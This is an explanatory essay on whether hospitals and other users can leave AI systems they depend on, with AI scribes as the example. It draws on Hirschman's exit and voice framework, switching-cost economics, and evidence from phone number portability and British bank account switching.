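# Can users and institutions leave AI systems they depend on?

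## What does it mean to leave an AI system?

Exit means ceasing to use a product or a supplier. The economist Albert Hirschman defined the term this way in 1970 and paired it with voice, which means staying and trying to change the supplier's conduct by complaining, negotiating or protesting. Someone who cancels one chatbot and subscribes to another has exited, and so has a company that scraps an AI system and hands the work back to its staff. Exit matters to the governance of AI because it could check suppliers without a regulator. This works only if customers are able to leave when a system gets worse, more expensive or less safe, because the fear of losing them gives the developer a reason to take care.

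### A hospital and its scribe

Hospitals that use AI to write medical notes are a useful running example. With consent, a tool called an ambient AI scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician. A large language model then turns the recording into a draft note, which the clinician reviews, edits and signs (*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, a paper on the Cleveland Clinic's rollout). By mid-2025, 1,744 of the US hospitals that keep their records in software from the company Epic, or nearly two-thirds, had such a tool, according to a study cited in Akula's *Beyond AI Scribes* (2026).

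Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville gave an ambient AI scribe to more than 2,400 clinicians on a single day, January 15, 2025. Wright, Nall and colleagues (2025) describe the software involved in *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology*. The doctor records the visit on an iPhone or iPad with Epic's mobile app. A transcript goes to Microsoft's cloud, and within minutes Microsoft's product, now named Dragon Copilot, supplies text that fills the note template in Epic. By the end of March, a fifth of visit notes contained such text. Of the 209 clinicians who answered a survey, 91% said they would be disappointed to lose the tool. That figure probably overstates how much clinicians value it, since the survey went only to people who had tried the scribe and 78% of them did not reply.

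### What there is to leave

A hospital that is unhappy with its AI scribe may want to leave any of several things. The narrowest is a model version. For example, the scribe's notes may have been fine until the provider replaced the model, and the hospital now wants the old model back or a different one.

An institution may also want to leave the provider, the company that makes the model. Alberta Health Services, which served about 5 million Canadians, switched providers with little trouble because it had built its own AI scribe with replaceable parts. *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation* (Vaid, Weldon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scribe started on OpenAI's GPT-4o and now runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude models, "a change made through configuration rather than re-engineering". But the scribe still runs on Snowflake, a commercial data platform that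 Vaid and colleagues acknowledge brought its own dependencies and costs.

Leaving the cloud and the surrounding software is therefore a separate step, and often the hardest. Vanderbilt could drop Microsoft and keep Epic, but dropping Epic would mean moving its medical records. Epic has 42% of the hospital market and launched its own scribe in February 2026, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*, so it now competes with the scribes that plug into its records.

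Customers do not always know which companies they depend on. On April 27, 2026, doctors in Britain who use Accurx Scribe could not sign in for 95 minutes. Accurx (2026) later explained that the fault was with Tandem Health, whose technology runs the product, so practices that chose Accurx Scribe also depended on Tandem.

Finally, the hospital may want to leave AI assistance altogether and have people write the notes.

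### Kinds of exit, and who decides

Switching means leaving for a rival product that does the same job. According to MedCity News' *Why Mount Sinai Chose Microsoft Over Abridge and Suki* (2026), Mount Sinai Health System in New York chose Microsoft over the other two companies and has since told Microsoft that the partnership may change now that Epic offers an AI scribe. Reversion means going back to doing the work without AI. Accurx's customers went back to typing for an hour and a half. For Vanderbilt, reversion would partly mean hiring scribes again, because the hospital covered about 40% of the tool's cost by ending contracts with remote human scribes and relying less on in-person ones.

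An exit is forced when a supplier, government or court withdraws the system, rather than the user choosing to leave. This happens routinely when suppliers retire models. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that it would remove GPT-4o on January 14, 2027 from its programming interface (API), through which other companies' software uses the model. That is three months' notice, although OpenAI's policy is to give at least six for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires faster action. A hospital that had fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further on its own examples) would lose that version on the same day. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models in *Model deprecations*, but Amazon sets its own dates for the Claude models it offers through its Bedrock cloud. A forced exit can also affect only some users. ChatGPT users lost the GPT-5.1 models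 on March 11, 2026, while developers kept them through the API, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Real departures mix these kinds. Derksen, Yekezare and colleagues (2026), in *Use of AI scribes in UK primary care*, surveyed 598 British general practitioners (GPs), of whom 40% were using an AI scribe and 23% had used one and stopped. The 136 who had stopped could give several reasons:

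| Reason for stopping | Share of past users |
|---|---|
| Practice did not support AI scribes | 32.4% |
| Legal liability | 27.9% |
| Scribe no longer available | 17.6% |
| Concerns about AI scribes | 14.7% |
| High cost | 14.7% |
| Too little benefit | 9.6% |
| Official request to stop | 8.8% |

Doctors who stop using a scribe because of cost, concerns or lack of benefit choose to leave. The exit is forced when the product is unavailable, and nearly forced when there is an official request to stop. The most common reason, that the doctor's own practice was an obstacle, fits neither category. About two-thirds of those who had stopped intended to use a scribe again, so many of them were not really rejecting the product.

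It therefore matters who has the choice. The EU's AI Act distinguishes three parties. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, reproduces the Act's definitions of two of them. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority for more than personal purposes. The Act's *Article 2* lists "affected persons" separately. At Vanderbilt, Microsoft is the provider, the hospital is the deployer and the patient is the affected person.

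Doctors are a difficult case because they use the tool every day but don't hold the contract. Clinicians quoted in *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* described hospitals choosing scribes through formal trials, some too short for a proper assessment. British GPs have more say. In the survey by Derksen and colleagues, 63% of current users had followed a colleague's recommendation, and only 26% used a scribe their practice had commissioned.

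Patients have the least power over AI scribes. In Alberta, doctors read from a script to tell patients that they can refuse the recording, or withdraw consent later, with no effect on their care. But patients cannot ask for a better scribe. Some seem to hold back information without refusing the scribe or complaining, which leaves the medical record less complete. Physicians interviewed for *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* noticed patients hesitating to disclose sensitive matters while a scribe was listening.

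### What holds a user in place

A switching cost is whatever a customer loses, spends or risks by changing supplier, including money, time, data and skill. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to investments specific to one seller that the buyer must repeat with the next. With AI, much of this investment consists of instructions. Companies write prompts, safety filters and multi-step workflows around one model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that rewording an instruction without changing its meaning can alter how well a model performs and which model performs best. A doctor who has adjusted an AI scribe's style has made a similar, smaller investment.

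A customer is locked in when switching costs exceed the gain from a better alternative. Suppose a hospital with 1,500 doctors on one scribe finds a rival that would save each doctor a minute a day, but moving would take two hours of each doctor's time. The move would take 3,000 hours and save 25 hours a day, so the hospital would recover that time after 120 working days. If it expects the market to change again before then, it stays. The more alike two products are, the less a customer gains by moving, so a smaller switching cost is enough to keep it where it is. This does little harm until the incumbent gets worse. Farrell and Klemperer (2007), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, stress that lock-in hinders customers from responding to such changes, and economists have long studied the power this gives a seller after the sale.

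A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Klemperer distinguishes direct effects, as in telephone networks, from indirect ones, where more users attract more complementary products. The network effects of AI scribes are mainly indirect. A doctor in Nashville gains little directly when one in Boston adopts the same tool, but scribe companies have more reason to build for Epic as more hospitals use it.

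Portability is the ability to take one's data, account or history to another supplier. A hospital that changes AI scribes keeps the finished notes in its own records but may lose the style settings stored in the old scribe. The European Union's Data Act, which gives customers of cloud services a right to switch, makes a similar distinction. Exportable data under the Act includes what customers put in, get out or help to generate, but excludes the provider's trade secrets and protected material.

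Interoperability is the ability of rival products to work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, supports it. According to *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026), MCP lowers switching costs, but applications built on it keep some provider-specific features, and stored memories and hosted databases are costly to export. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has urged AI companies to promote interoperability and portability.

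Close integration with one product can make an AI system harder to leave. Alberta's scribe does not connect to Epic, so doctors copy the note and paste it across. That makes the scribe easy to abandon, but its users gave workflow integration one of their lowest ratings.

Multi-homing means using two or more rival products at once. The 240 current users in the British survey named about 400 scribes in total, which suggests that many use more than one, though some may have counted products they had only tried.

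### Four tests of a realistic exit

An exit that exists in a contract may still be impossible in practice. It is realistic only if it passes each of four tests.

1. There is somewhere acceptable to go. Mount Sinai's digital chief called Microsoft and Abridge "relatively close" in the hospital's evaluation, so it had a second choice. Human note-taking also counts as a destination, provided that people who can do it are still available.

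2. What matters can be taken along. The Data Act's nearest standard is "functional equivalence": for features that both services share, the new one should give a materially comparable result from the same input. Patients of Forward, a US startup with an AI-driven "doctor-in-a-box", had far less than that. When it announced its closure, some could not get their medical records, as Becker's ASC's *Patients scramble to retrieve records after startup abruptly closes* relates.

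3. The user can finish the move in the time available. Sixty days may be ample for changing a model by configuration. They would not cover a new scribe chosen as Vanderbilt chose its first, with an eight-month pilot. In Alberta, governance and privacy review set the pace more than programming did.

4. The loss on the way is bearable. Accurx's risk assessment of its outage describes a doctor who relies on the scribe in a complex consultation, takes no notes and leaves important details out of the record. It rated the risk as moderate, partly because clinicians know how to take notes by hand. The size of the everyday loss is harder to pin down. Vanderbilt's respondents thought the tool saved them six minutes per visit, which would come to two hours over twenty visits, whereas the measured savings that Derksen and colleagues review reach at most about 20 minutes a day.

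Passing all four protects the customer who leaves. But leaving holds a supplier to account only if the supplier notices and knows why the customer left. Microsoft knows why it might lose Mount Sinai because the hospital has said why. OpenAI was probably in a different position in Alberta. Snowflake supplied the model, so OpenAI may have seen only a dip in traffic. Sometimes the customer cannot identify the cause either. When the vendor controls updates, they can change how a tool behaves, and the organisation using it has little means of inspecting them. *When is AI "just another innovation"?* raises this problem for health care.

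### Two views of how easy it is

On one view, leaving is easy because rival models are close substitutes. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that large general-purpose models are becoming commodities, in part because their makers train them mostly on public text that any competent team can process. *Antitrust Similarities and Differences Between Browser Competition and AI Competition* (Chan, Fukushima and Sengupta, 2026) adds that consumers already use several AI products side by side, which makes it less likely that one supplier will take the whole market. On this view, few customers even need to move. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* argues that a credible open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware, forces closed providers to offer better terms even if nobody adopts it.

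The opposing view is that customers who depend on an AI system can leave it in name only. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) gives a formal model of how this happens. A deployer may monitor its AI system and find faults, but if switching is too expensive, it can do little about them, and the vendor has less reason to fix them. People who hold this view can accept that the models are alike, because they think the customer is tied to everything that has developed around the model.

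The same evidence can be used to argue that customers are locked in or that they stay by choice. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many models. Between May and September 2025, closed models, which customers can reach only as a service, handled about 80% of the text there. They cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens (word fragments), against $0.23 for open models that reached about 90% of their performance. Changing models on OpenRouter takes little technical work, and customers who paid more may have found the extra performance worth the price. The startup Lindy evidently did not, and reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek.

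## When does the possibility of leaving discipline a supplier?

Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) starts from a firm whose product has got worse for no good reason, perhaps because its managers have become careless. They could fix the problem if they noticed it and had a reason to act. Economists usually expect customers to provide both the warning and the reason by leaving, since the fall in revenue makes managers look for the cause. Hirschman thought this could happen, but only under particular conditions.

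One condition is that enough customers leave, but not too many. Hirschman distinguished alert customers, who notice a decline and quickly go elsewhere, from inert ones, who notice late or do nothing. A firm is most likely to recover when it has some of each, because the alert customers warn the managers by leaving and the inert ones keep paying while the managers fix the problem. Managers get no warning if every customer is inert, while a single lapse can ruin a firm whose customers are all alert, even if it would have put things right within months.

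Departures must also cause a loss that the supplier notices. Hirschman (1980), a follow-up article to the book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, describes markets where dissatisfied customers move back and forth between equally bad suppliers. Each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, so none of them learns that anything is wrong.

### How many customers have to leave

Suppose a supplier earns a margin of m a year on each customer and could save k per customer by weakening a safeguard, for example by testing its AI system less thoroughly before each update. If a share x of the customers then leaves, the supplier earns (1 − x)(m + k) for each customer it started with, instead of m. Its profit rises as long as x is below k/(m + k).

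If the supplier's margin is $100 per customer and removing the safeguard saves $10 per customer, the threshold is 10/110, or about 9.1%. If 9% of customers leave, the supplier earns $100.10 per original customer, slightly more than before. If 10% leave, it earns $99 and would have done better to keep the safeguard.

That may seem a low bar, but only customers who notice the change and care about it will think of leaving. If half of them do, more than 18% of that half must be able to leave. The required share rises quickly as fewer customers notice:

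| Customers who notice and care | Share of them who must leave to make the cut unprofitable |
|---|---|
| All | More than 9.1% |
| Half | More than 18.2% |
| A quarter | More than 36.4% |
| One in ten | More than 90.9% |
| One in twenty | Impossible, even if all of them leave |

Discipline also depends on how many of the lost customers the supplier replaces. If 12% of its customers leave but it gains the equivalent of 5% from an equally careless rival, its net loss is 7% and it still gains from being careless.

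Strong price competition can weaken the discipline that the threat of leaving imposes on a supplier, because it reduces the profit lost with each customer. A supplier that earns only $10 per customer and can save another $10 per customer by cutting the safeguard comes out ahead if fewer than half its customers leave. This calculation leaves out lawsuits, fines and the new customers whom a bad reputation would put off, all of which make cutting the safeguard less attractive.

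### Who leaves first

When a price goes up, the first customers to leave are those who barely thought the product worth buying. Hirschman argued that a fall in quality can instead drive away the customers who valued the product most, because they are often the ones who mind the decline most. If a better product is available at a higher price, they will pay for it, while less demanding customers stay.

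The customers who leave first can also be the ones who would have complained most effectively. One of Hirschman's examples was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though trucks competed with it. The shippers most likely to fight for better service had switched to trucks. Their departure did not hurt the railway's managers much, because public money covered the losses. Hirschman saw a similar risk in state schools when the parents who care most about education move their children to private ones.

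The same could happen with AI scribes. A hospital that audits its notes is more likely than others to find a fault and better able to describe it. If it moves to a rival without complaining, the supplier loses the customer best able to report faults and keeps the hospitals that never check. Hirschman thought loyalty could delay this, because customers who feel attached to a supplier, or who expect it to improve, stay longer and complain before they leave.

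But complaints from people who can't leave are easy to ignore. Hirschman, quoted in Cato Unbound's *Voice, Exit, and Innovation*, argues that complaints work much better with a threat of exit behind them. The threat can be unspoken, provided everyone understands that leaving is possible. Mount Sinai is in this position with Microsoft. Easy exit makes customers less willing to complain, but Hirschman says it increases their ability to complain "with effect."

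### A test on airline passengers

Because the two effects work in opposite directions, Hirschman could not say whether customers complain more or less when they have more alternatives. In *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017) built a model to answer the question and tested it on US airlines.

In their model, a customer whose service has got worse can complain, which takes some effort. The firm can then offer a concession, such as compensation or better service in future. If it offers nothing, the customer leaves for good. Complaining is worthwhile only if the concession is worth at least the effort, and the firm will offer that much only if the customer's future business is worth more to it. Both hold when

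δ(p − c) / (1 − δ(1 − s)) ≥ C

where p − c is the price minus the cost of serving the customer, C is the effort of complaining, s is the chance of a quality problem in any period, and δ is the weight that the firm gives to the next period's profit relative to this one's.

Suppose δ is 0.9 and s is 0.1. A customer who brings in $10 per period is then worth a concession of up to about $47, while one who brings in $1 is worth less than $5. If complaining takes $5 worth of effort, only the more profitable customer has a reason to complain.

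Competition drives prices towards cost, so firms in a very competitive market have little reason to keep any particular customer happy. A complete monopoly can ignore a customer's threat to leave, because the customer has nowhere else to go and will return. Gans and colleagues therefore expected voice, or complaining, to work best between these extremes, where the firm earns a good margin and the customer still has an alternative. Within that range, they predicted more complaints where a firm is more dominant.

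To test this, they bought every tweet from August 2012 to July 2014 that mentioned one of seven large US airlines. They removed retweets, irrelevant messages (such as those about the football club Manchester United), and tweets from the days around Hurricane Sandy and a bomb hoax, which left 3.86 million tweets. Where they could tell which city a passenger was from, they matched the tweets to official records of flights from that city that left more than 15 minutes late or were cancelled.

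Gans and colleagues compared good and bad days for the same airline in the same city, then checked whether bad days produced a larger rise in tweets where the airline had a large share of the flights. A simple comparison between cities would have been misleading, since a dominant airline may also run a worse service.

Gans and colleagues found that passengers sent more tweets on days with more delays, especially negative tweets and ones that mentioned lateness. The increase was larger where the airline was dominant. Airlines were also more likely to reply to passengers from cities they dominated and to those who mentioned a frequent-flyer programme. The *Online Appendix to Exit, Tweets, and Loyalty* reports that airlines replied publicly to 21% of tweets overall and to 36% of those addressed to their own accounts.

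Local telephone service in the US shows a similar pattern. Gans and colleagues report that Beard, Macher and Mayo, in *Market Structure, Quality and Consumer Behavior*, found fewer complaints about phone companies in more competitive markets. Those complaints went to the federal regulator, so they are weaker evidence of how customers bargain with a company directly.

The airline study is good evidence that customers speak up when service gets worse and that companies pay more attention to the customers they most want to keep. It is weaker evidence of discipline, because Gans and colleagues looked at airlines' replies on Twitter and did not measure whether complaints made flights more punctual. Passengers also know when their flight is late, which makes lateness much easier to complain about than most safety problems.

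### Low prices first, high prices later

In the airline model, customers can change supplier with almost no expense or effort. Hirschman assumed something similar in his book, but admitted in the follow-up article that he had taken easy exit too much for granted. Switching can be harder for a company that buys a specialised product, for example, because it may have to teach each new supplier what it needs.

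The simplest model of switching costs in Farrell and Klemperer has two periods and two identical firms that cannot commit to future prices. Suppose each firm spends $50 a year to serve a customer, and changing firms in the second year would cost the customer $20. In that year the rival would lose money by charging less than $50, so the current supplier can charge just under $70 and keep the customer. Both firms know this, so they compete for the customer in the first year until the price falls to $30, which is $20 below cost.

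The customer pays $100 over the two years, the same as without switching costs. In this model lock-in does no harm overall, because firms give customers their later profits in advance as a discount. A low introductory price suggests that the supplier expects to charge more later, but it is not a sign of wrongdoing.

Farrell and Klemperer don't think real markets usually work this well. Very low introductory prices attract people who leave as soon as the offer ends, so firms may spend the money on marketing instead, which doesn't benefit the customer. Firms also tend to focus on their existing customers and make little effort to win over their rivals'. A firm with many captive customers prefers a high price when it must charge old and new customers the same, which Klemperer calls the "fat-cat" effect. Klemperer reports that switching costs raise profits and leave society worse off in most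 theoretical models, though he adds that there is little convincing evidence from real markets.

Farrell and Klemperer mention only briefly the point that matters most for safety, which is that a firm can exploit captive customers through low quality as well as high prices. In the example, the supplier could keep charging $50 in the second year and let the service become worth almost $20 less to the customer before the customer had reason to leave. A long fixed-price contract does not solve this if the parties can't also agree on future quality. A hospital can easily write the price of an AI scribe into a three-year contract, but it is much harder to specify how carefully the supplier will test every update.

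### The case that switching costs help customers

Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, dispute the usual conclusion that switching costs raise prices. When customers are reluctant to switch, a firm has a motive to charge its existing customers more, but also a motive to charge less now to win customers who will be likely to stay. In a two-period model, the firm charges less in the first period and more in the second. In a market with no end date, it must always weigh both motives at once, and either may be stronger.

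Their model has no final period, its products differ, and its customers sometimes switch despite the cost. As switching costs increase from zero, average prices first fall and then rise. In one version with two identical firms, a customer who stays with the same brand 77% of the time still pays less on average than one who faces no switching costs.

Dubé and colleagues then estimated switching costs from shoppers' purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine. Shops don't charge a fee for changing brands, so these costs consist of habit and the bother of choosing again. They came to between 15% and 60% of the product's price. When the researchers used these estimates in a fuller version of the model, prices were lower with switching costs than without them. The published version of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?* reports a reduction of up to 18%, and prices did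 not rise even when switching costs were about as large as the product's price.

This is a serious objection to the idea that any obstacle to leaving is bad for customers. But the lower prices come from simulations and depend on firms planning ahead. When Dubé and colleagues assumed that firms ignore future profits, prices rose steadily with switching costs. The benefit also disappears once switching costs are large enough. A company that has built its software around one AI model may face much higher switching costs than a shopper changing margarine brands.

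The result also concerns price, which customers see before they buy. A firm that wants to attract customers who will later be locked in will compete on what they can compare beforehand. It has reason to offer a discount or an impressive demonstration, but little reason to maintain a safeguard they can't see.

### Waiting for everyone else

Sometimes each user would move if the others did too. Suppose 51 people all use the same messaging service and are all in contact with one another. The old service is worth 10 to each person, plus 1 for every contact they can reach on it. A new service is worth 30, plus 1 for every contact they can reach there.

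| Choice | Value to one person |
|---|---|
| Everyone stays | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| One person moves alone | 30 + 0 = 30 |
| Everyone moves | 30 + 50 = 80 |

Suppose every user would gain 20 if they all moved to a better service, but the first to move would lose 30. People then stay with the worse service, even though nobody has to pay a fee or retype any data to leave. Farrell and Klemperer call this a collective switching cost. Economists have since measured traps of this kind on social media.

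The trap has a tipping point. Someone with n contacts on the new service gets 30 + n there and 60 − n on the old one, so they are better off moving once n is above 15. After 16 people have moved, the other 35 have good reason to follow. A new company could try to reach that point by compensating early movers for their losses. If people consider only where their contacts are today, the first person needs 30 in compensation, the second 28, and so on, for a total of 240. The group gains 1,020 if everyone moves. This is one reason why new companies with plenty of money offer their products below cost, and why a better service without such funding may fail.

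Users' expectations of one another can keep them with a supplier, just as the expense of switching can. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in 1985 that users need not get stuck if they all want the new product and know that the others do. The last user will move if everybody else has, the one before can count on that, and so on back to the first. When users are unsure what others want, each may wait for someone else to begin, and all of them can get stuck, which economists call excess inertia. Users can also rush to a new product when they would have done better to stay, which is called excess momentum.

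Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro studied how suppliers take advantage of these expectations. A large firm may prefer that its product not work with rivals' products, because compatibility would remove the advantage of having more users. In the example, if people on the two services could message each other, someone who moved alone would get 80 immediately, so no one would be trapped. They also described a firm that everyone believes could offer the best product if it had to. In Klemperer's account of their argument, customers may keep choosing this firm because they expect it to win back any users it loses, so it never has to offer that product.

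How far this applies to AI depends on who decides. Someone who uses a chatbot alone can ignore what other people use. A hospital can move all its staff at once, as Vanderbilt did with its scribe, so nobody has to wait for colleagues to switch. The problem is more likely to arise between organisations, for example when a hospital hesitates to choose a small supplier because it doubts that other companies will make their products work with that supplier's.

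### Why safety is a hard case

In all these theories, customers can discipline a supplier more easily than they often can in practice. Farrell and Klemperer assume that customers know the quality of every product before they buy. In the airline model, customers notice at once when the service gets worse. Often neither assumption holds for safety, because serious failures can be too rare for any one user to notice a change in how often they happen.

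Suppose an AI scribe makes a dangerous error in one note out of 10,000, and a careless update doubles the rate. A doctor who writes 20 notes a day for 220 days produces 4,400 notes a year. This doctor would see such an error about once every two years before the update and a little less than once a year after it. Even after the update, the doctor has about a 41% chance of going a year without one. In a hospital with 1,500 doctors, the number of errors would rise from about 660 a year to 1,320. The hospital could detect that difference, but only if it checked enough notes and recorded what it found.

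Large customers with good records are therefore much better placed than individuals to leave for safety reasons. If the hospital publishes its findings, customers who could never have discovered the problem themselves can also act on them. Without such information, most customers are in the bottom rows of the first table, where the freedom to leave makes no difference.

Hirschman came to similar conclusions in the follow-up article, where he discusses the economist Kenneth Arrow's work on medical care, drugs and cars. Sellers in these markets know far more than buyers, so neither leaving nor complaining is likely to protect buyers adequately, and some form of public intervention or professional self-regulation seems necessary. Arrow put particular weight on ethical codes, for example about what sellers must disclose.

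Sometimes neither the supplier nor its customers know what good quality is. Hirschman's example is day care for small children, which people demanded before anyone had clear standards for it. Customers then mainly need to teach the supplier, and complaints do this better than departures because they contain details. AI developers may be in a similar position when they don't understand why a model fails, and a hospital's examples of bad notes would help them more than a cancelled contract.

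Hirschman expected people to speak up about safety in any case. Customers will switch brands if a food tastes worse or a car is ugly, he wrote, but they will protest if the food is a health hazard or the car is dangerous. He reasoned that some people find it rewarding to work for a public cause, so complaining no longer feels like a burden to them. This is plausible for dangers that people know about, but it does not help with hazards that nobody has noticed.

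Harm to people outside the contract is a separate problem that better information alone would not solve. Suppose the earlier supplier, which saves $10 per customer by weakening a safeguard, passes on $4 of this as a lower price. The customer expects $1 of extra harm to itself, so it gains $3, and the supplier gains $6. If the weaker safeguard also causes $20 of harm to other people, such as patients whose records contain mistakes, everyone together is $11 worse off. The customer still has no financial reason to leave, even if it knows about this harm.

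Easier switching can even increase the harm. Customers of a more careful, more expensive supplier now have a reason to move to the careless one, which puts pressure on the careful supplier to copy it. The possibility of leaving still disciplines both suppliers, but it pushes them to lower prices in ways that harm other people.

Some customers care about harm to others and will pay to avoid it. Hirschman describes US universities that owned shares in large companies around 1970 and came under pressure from students and staff over pollution and racial discrimination. Most decided to keep their shares and use their votes to change company policy. A book that grew out of the debate at Yale recommended selling only after other attempts to correct a serious wrong had failed.

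Liability law can give customers a reason to leave a supplier even if they don't care about harm to others. If a hospital has to compensate patients for the $20 of harm in the example, its gain of $3 becomes a loss of $17, and it has a strong reason to find a safer supplier. Doctors respond to this kind of risk, as the British GPs did when they gave up their scribes over liability.

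## What happened when phone and bank customers were given the right to switch?

Regulators have tried for decades to strengthen customers' threat to leave by making it easier to switch. The best evidence of the results comes from phone companies and banks, because their customers gained specific new rights on known dates. Phone prices usually fell afterwards, at least where switching was quick. In Britain, moving a bank account now takes about a week and is rarely late, but fewer than 3% of account holders use the official switching service in a year.

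### Keeping the phone number

Number portability lets customers keep their phone number when they change company. Before it existed, the number showed which company should carry a call. American businesses, for example, used 800 numbers so that customers could call them for free, and from 1986 the three digits after 800 identified the long-distance company. A business that left AT&T for its rival MCI therefore had to give up the number printed on its catalogues, advertisements and stationery.

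On May 1, 1993, local phone companies began looking up each 800 number in a database that listed the carrier its owner had chosen, so a business could switch carriers and keep its number. *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?* (Viard, 2007) notes that the technology had been available since 1987. A court ruling that it belonged to AT&T delayed portability by six years.

A business that switched still had to negotiate a new contract and run two systems side by side during the move. But when number portability began, regulators also let AT&T's large customers cancel their existing contracts, so portability was not the only change that made leaving easier.

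### What happened to prices

Easier switching would not necessarily lower prices. Dubé and colleagues argued that switching costs can push prices down when companies compete for new customers who are likely to stay. This was plausible in the toll-free market because it was growing quickly, with almost nine times as many minutes in 1999 as in 1985. US rules also prevented companies from charging old customers more than new ones, so each company had to weigh both groups when it set a price.

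Viard tested this on 219 contracts that AT&T issued or revised for large businesses between 1990 and 1994. Some included toll-free calls. Others covered only services that had always been portable, so their prices suggest what would have happened without the change. Before portability, contracts with toll-free calls cost 4.9% more than those without. Afterward, their prices fell by 7.8% and the gap disappeared, while prices on the other contracts did not change significantly.

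Toll-free calls made up less than a third of the average contract, so Viard estimates that the price of the calls themselves fell by about 14%. Prices fell about as much for toll-free services that businesses bought separately, and MCI's prices fell as well as AT&T's. Almost half of the fall on the large contracts came after regulators decided on portability but before it took effect, because AT&T was already responding to the prospect that customers would be able to leave.

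US mobile customers gained the same right in November 2003. Park (2011), in *The economic impact of wireless number portability*, found that the average price fell by only $0.19 a month (1%) for the smallest plans, but by $3.64 (4.8%) for medium plans and $10.29 (6.8%) for the largest. An earlier version of the paper suggests that phone companies had been charging more to groups that found it harder to switch. Viard's results fit this explanation, since prices fell most on AT&T's largest contracts.

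*Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) estimates that US mobile prices fell by an average of 5.4%, or about $130 over a two-year contract. All the major US markets introduced number portability at once, so it is harder to rule out other causes than in Viard's study. European countries introduced it at different times, which makes them a better comparison. Cho, Ferreira and Telang (2013) studied 47 operators in 15 EU countries for *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* and also found that prices fell. The average fall was 7.9%, according to the version quoted in Managerial Econ's *Switching Costs and Competition* (2013).

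South Korea is an exception. *Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) describes a study which found that portability cut switching costs there by more than 35% and that more customers of the largest operators then moved. Yet prices, which had already been falling by about 7% a year, showed no obvious change. *Estimating the extent of potential competition in the Korean mobile telecommunications market* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2006) also found that switching costs fell considerably but remained significant.

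### Where the customers went

Chen and colleagues also compared the networks' quality using scores from the magazine Consumer Reports. AT&T had the lowest quality and Verizon the highest, and the two companies cut prices by nearly the same amount, 5.7% and 5.6%. AT&T's average market share then fell by 4.2 percentage points, more than a fifth of its share, while Verizon's rose by 1.3 points. Some customers had apparently put up with a worse network to keep their number.

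Compared with the price studies, this is better evidence that customers can punish poor quality by leaving. But phone users notice when calls fail, and they could read independent test results, so it is weak evidence about defects that users can't see.

Easier switching does not necessarily help small companies. Using evidence from Hong Kong, Shi, Chiang and Rhee argue in *Price Competition with Reduced Consumer Switching Costs* (2006) that letting mobile customers keep their numbers when they switch can speed up market concentration even as it lowers prices. Large networks could offer cheap calls between their own customers, and people who could keep their numbers had less reason to stay with a small network.

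### Five days or longer

Lyons compared 30 countries between 1999 and 2006, grouping those with mobile number portability by their official time limit for transferring a number. Where the limit was five days or less, the average price per minute fell by about 8–9% at first and by 12–15% once the full effect appeared, after about a year. In countries with a longer limit, portability had no significant effect on prices.

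Lyons chose five days because it divided the data into two groups of similar size, so it is not an exact threshold. The study used official targets for transfer times because most countries did not publish the actual times, and it could not account for the fees that some companies charged for moving a number. Countries that required fast transfers may also have regulated their phone companies more strictly in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

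British experience suggests that faster transfers encourage customers to keep their phone numbers when they switch companies. According to research that Lyons cites, moving a mobile number in the UK took 25 days on average at first, and only 12% of residential customers who switched kept their number. When the average fell to five days, the share rose to 18%. Among businesses, it rose from about half, counting those that kept at least some of their numbers, to 80%. A study of six countries concluded that fewer customers can end up transferring their numbers when it takes more than about two days, though cutting the time further does not always attract more people. Small fees did not seem to deter many customers.

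### Moving a bank account

A current account (a checking account in the US) is harder to move than a phone number because employers, landlords and utility companies all hold its details. If one of them keeps using the old details, wages may go missing or a bill may go unpaid.

Britain's Current Account Switch Service, launched in 2013, tries to remove this risk. The customer chooses a new bank and a switch date. The service moves all regular payments to the new account by that date, then closes the old one. For the next 36 months, it redirects any payments sent to or requested from the old account. A guarantee covers the whole process, according to *Strategic review of markets remedies* (2026) by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator.

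The service works well by its own measures. The Current Account Switch Service (2026) reports that it completed 99.3% of switches within seven working days between April and June 2026, and that 92% of people who had used it in the past three years were satisfied. Customers can also move their payments and keep the old account open, but they then lose the guarantee and the redirection. Only about 1% of switches are done this way.

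Pay.UK's *Current Account Switch Service records highest quarter of switching since 2023* (2026) gives the latest figure, 411,384 switches between July and September 2026. Retail Banker International puts the number of British adults with a current account at 51 million, which gives these approximate annual rates:

| Period | Switches | Share of account holders |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1,457,165 | 2.9% |
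| 2024 | about 1.2 million | 2.3% |
| 2025 | 1,054,521 | 2.1% |
| October 2025 to September 2026 | about 1.37 million | 2.7% |

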